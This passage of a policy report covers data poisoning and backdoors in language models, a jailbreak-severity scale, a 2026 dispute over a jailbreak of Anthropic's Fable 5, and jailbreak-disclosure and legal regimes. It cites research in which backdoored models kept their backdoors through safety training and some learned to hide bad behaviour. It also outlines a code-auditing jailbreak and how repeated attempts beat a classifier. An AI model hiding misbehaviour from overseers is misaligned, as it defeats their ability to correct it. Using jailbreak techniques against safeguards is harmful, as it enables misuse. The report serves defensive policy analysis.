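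Ordinary post-training removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment, so their warning that a real fix may mean retraining from scratch seems too pessimistic for some slants. Training aimed at a specific false claim might remove more. But planted false facts survived post-training in the 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so a developer has to measure the result, and should do so with questions it did not use in the repair. For example, a model that has learned to answer "The measles vaccine is still available" may continue to advise a parent to go abroad for it.

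The case for retraining is much stronger when a model has a backdoor and nobody knows the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave models backdoors that persisted through safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to hide it better. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that government fund research into ways to "train out" unknown backdoors, which suggests no dependable method exists yet. They also expect that restarting a leading company's training run would be "financially catastrophic".

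An agency does not have to wait for any of this, because it can switch to another company's model. The developer has to use its provenance records to find the planted text before it retrains, because retraining on the same data would not help. Banerjee and Aarne think that tracing a known bad behaviour to the documents that caused it is an open problem, but a more tractable one than catching every kind of poison in advance.

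### Triage a jailbreak by severity

A developer that receives three reports of jailbreaks in one morning has to decide which to fix first. A draft scale from Anthropic rates jailbreaks that help with hacking from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores for four things:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
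- breadth: how many different attacks it works for
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it gets a 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would get a 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Reviewers can raise a final rating, for example when no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

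A public agency can't judge a jailbreak only by whether it gives hackers a new ability, because one that makes a benefits chatbot insult pensioners gives them none. The agency should also ask whether the jailbreak can expose a record or change a payment, and whether staff could undo the damage.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a similar scale for all developers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

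After patching a serious jailbreak, the developer should search old logs to see who had already used it and what they obtained. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. A search of that data would miss any use from two months before the jailbreak was reported. The developer then adds the jailbreak to the library it regularly retests.

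### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and a widely used model went offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners who use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

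On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the order gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The company called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked only one kind of task.

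Anthropic's later tests supported this view. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate 0 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion and designed the scale after the dispute began, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

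#### Whether the order was proportionate

The government had some reason for caution. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors would bypass the safeguards. Anthropic says the model behind those safeguards can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after its release, nobody could be sure that a narrow jailbreak would not lead to a wider one. Unlike a suspension, an attack on a power grid may be impossible to reverse. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

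Even so, the order was far broader than the known flaw. It cut off people who used the model for other work and the defenders who relied on Mythos 5. The government could have set a deadline for a patch, or asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests in the meantime. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove, so a partial restriction was workable.

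Later tests also raise the question of whether models are held to the same standard. In July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5. FAR.AI ran these tests after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and a jailbreak matters more in a more capable model. Still, as Anthropic argued at the time, withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would leave few available.

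#### The fix and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks such requests. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

An attacker can try again after being blocked. At a 1 per cent success rate, about 300 independent attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says anything the classifier misses lacks the detail an attacker would need. Still, the classifier works best alongside limits on repeated attempts.

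It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days about tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. A government that demands a fast fix should expect this, because the quickest way to block a technique is often to block everything that resembles it.

### Report jailbreaks to people who can fix them

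When the order arrived, Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted it. Someone who finds a jailbreak should normally send the developer enough detail to reproduce it, and should warn the government at the same time if the danger is serious.

Many companies make it difficult to disclose jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving such weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company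 has fixed the flaw. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. They can tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays no rewards.

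Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI into the center's process. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from more outside testing, but the unanswered email is a concrete example of the problem.

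A software flaw usually has a definite fix, but a variant of a patched jailbreak may still work, so publishing the full method after a fixed period could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret and let researchers publish only a general account. A public body could adopt the same rule for its own chatbot, provide an address for reports, and promise not to prosecute people who test the chatbot in good faith.

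### Divide the duties

Each organisation should be responsible for what it can actually change:

| Who | During a campaign | Before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Patch the model, search its logs, warn customers and other developers | Keep provenance records and a public channel for reports |
| Agency | Block sources, correct briefings, switch models if necessary | Write testing, notice and exit rights into contracts |
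| Platform, such as a search engine or cloud host | Label or demote deceptive pages, suspend linked accounts | Publish its rules and offer appeals |
| Legislature | Leave individual cases to regulators and courts | Decide who may suspend a model, on what evidence and with what appeal |

The last duty was missing in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, but also argues that if they do, they should follow a predictable process.

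Existing laws cover only some of these duties, and none of them reaches every kind of campaign.

#### US contract terms

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the GSA clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what an agency buys and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Suppliers must report security incidents that may affect this data within 72 hours of discovery. They must also disclose whether anyone has changed the model to meet a foreign government's requests or rules. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that a contractor remains responsible even if another company controls the model.

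The clause regulates suppliers and doesn't apply to any publisher, whether the Pravda network or a hotel chain. But it lets an agency respond to the effects of a campaign. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may test a model for bias and truthfulness and suspend its use at any time.

The reporting rules do not clearly cover planted text. A developer that unknowingly trained on Pravda articles has not changed its model at Russia's request, and a supplier could argue that a slanted answer is not a security incident. GSA seems to have seen part of the problem. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA asked for comments on whether its June draft dealt with covert changes under foreign control. An agency can remove the doubt by naming data poisoning in its own contract.

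Military buyers will have separate rules. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors that covers "data poisoning risks" and tampering. The law sets no deadline for the framework. An earlier cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors began with a law for the 2020 financial year and took years to finish, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. Section 1512 requires a policy for the Pentagon's own systems that also addresses jailbreaks, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

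The free-speech objection to the GSA clause is that officials could use it to make a chatbot agree with them. The clause lets them test for "unsolicited ideological content", and if a company sells nearly the same model to everyone, pressure on the company could change what the public reads. Supporters can reply that any buyer may set standards for what it buys. GSA also dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and now asks only for reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. This answers part of the objection, but the clause still lets the government test for any other factor it chooses. Agencies should publish their criteria so that outsiders can spot misuse.

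Since December 2025, White House guidance has also required suppliers to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) reports that the guidance exempts national security systems and models under open-source licences. The requirement therefore doesn't cover some of the systems where planted text could do the most harm.

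#### Foreign-agent disclosure

FARA applies to U.S. contractors, such as Clock Tower X, that work for foreign clients. It has little effect on a company in Crimea such as TigerWeb, and it does not cover American companies and parties that campaign on their own behalf.

The law already requires a "conspicuous" label, but a label in a page's footer rarely reaches a chatbot's users. Congress or the Justice Department could require the sponsor's name in the first sentence of each article and in the page's code, where software can find it.

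FARA bans no opinion, and labels showing who paid for an argument help readers judge it. Critics object that such labels make lawful opinions look suspect, and that an American charity with foreign funding may stay silent to avoid registering. The worry about charities is a good reason to apply a stricter label only to paid work for governments and political parties.

#### EU sanctions on outlets

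Since March 2022 the EU has banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, including online, and it has since added other Russian outlets. The bans apply only to named organisations, not to others who share their opinions. They have not stopped the Pravda network from republishing the banned material. The sanctions on TigerWeb freeze its assets and forbid people in the EU from funding it, but they do not by themselves require search engines to remove its sites. It is unclear whether a chatbot breaks the bans when it quotes an RT article.

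The free-speech objection to the EU's ban is stronger than the one to FARA, because a ban stops Europeans from hearing an outlet at all. When RT's French branch sued, the EU's General Court ruled in July 2022 that the ban was a proportionate and temporary response to state-controlled propaganda for a war. That reasoning would not justify a ban on the Hanover Institute or a lobby group. For disputed sources outside wartime, a label does less damage to free speech than a ban.

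#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems include those that help decide who receives public benefits. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to amendments that postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to test and secure them since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

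The Act puts the duty on whoever supplies the system, and that duty applies whether the planted text came from Russia, a competitor or a protester. The Act does not punish those who publish the text. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A chatbot that only explains library opening hours would not count as high-risk.

A developer that fears a fine might delete controversial but lawful text. Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 15 requires a resilient system, and that a developer can meet this requirement with provenance records and tests, without removing disputed opinions from its training data. Regulators could reduce the risk by stating that a slanted article does not count as an attack merely because a model learned from it.

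#### Sharing threat information

Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre in which AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. A company might report a new poisoning method, and an intelligence agency might identify the group behind it. They also want explicit antitrust protection for this sharing, because existing protections may not cover information about data poisoning. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a similar centre, but for critical infrastructure that uses AI rather than for the companies that build it.

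Some sharing already happens. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information, but their agreement doesn't include government or have that legal protection. In its April memo, the White House promised to share what it knows about distillation. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards.

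Sharing information would help most against campaigns that spread their accounts or websites across several companies. Members can avoid interfering with lawful persuasion if they exchange only evidence of deception or intrusion, such as fake identities, hidden instructions and backdoor triggers. But a shared list of suspect sites could threaten free speech by becoming a blacklist, drawn up partly by intelligence agencies, that publishers can neither see nor challenge. Supporters can reply that a warning does not oblige any developer to remove a site, but this is convincing only if developers face no penalty for ignoring it. A law that grants antitrust protection for sharing should therefore rule out such penalties and entitle listed publishers to an explanation and an appeal.
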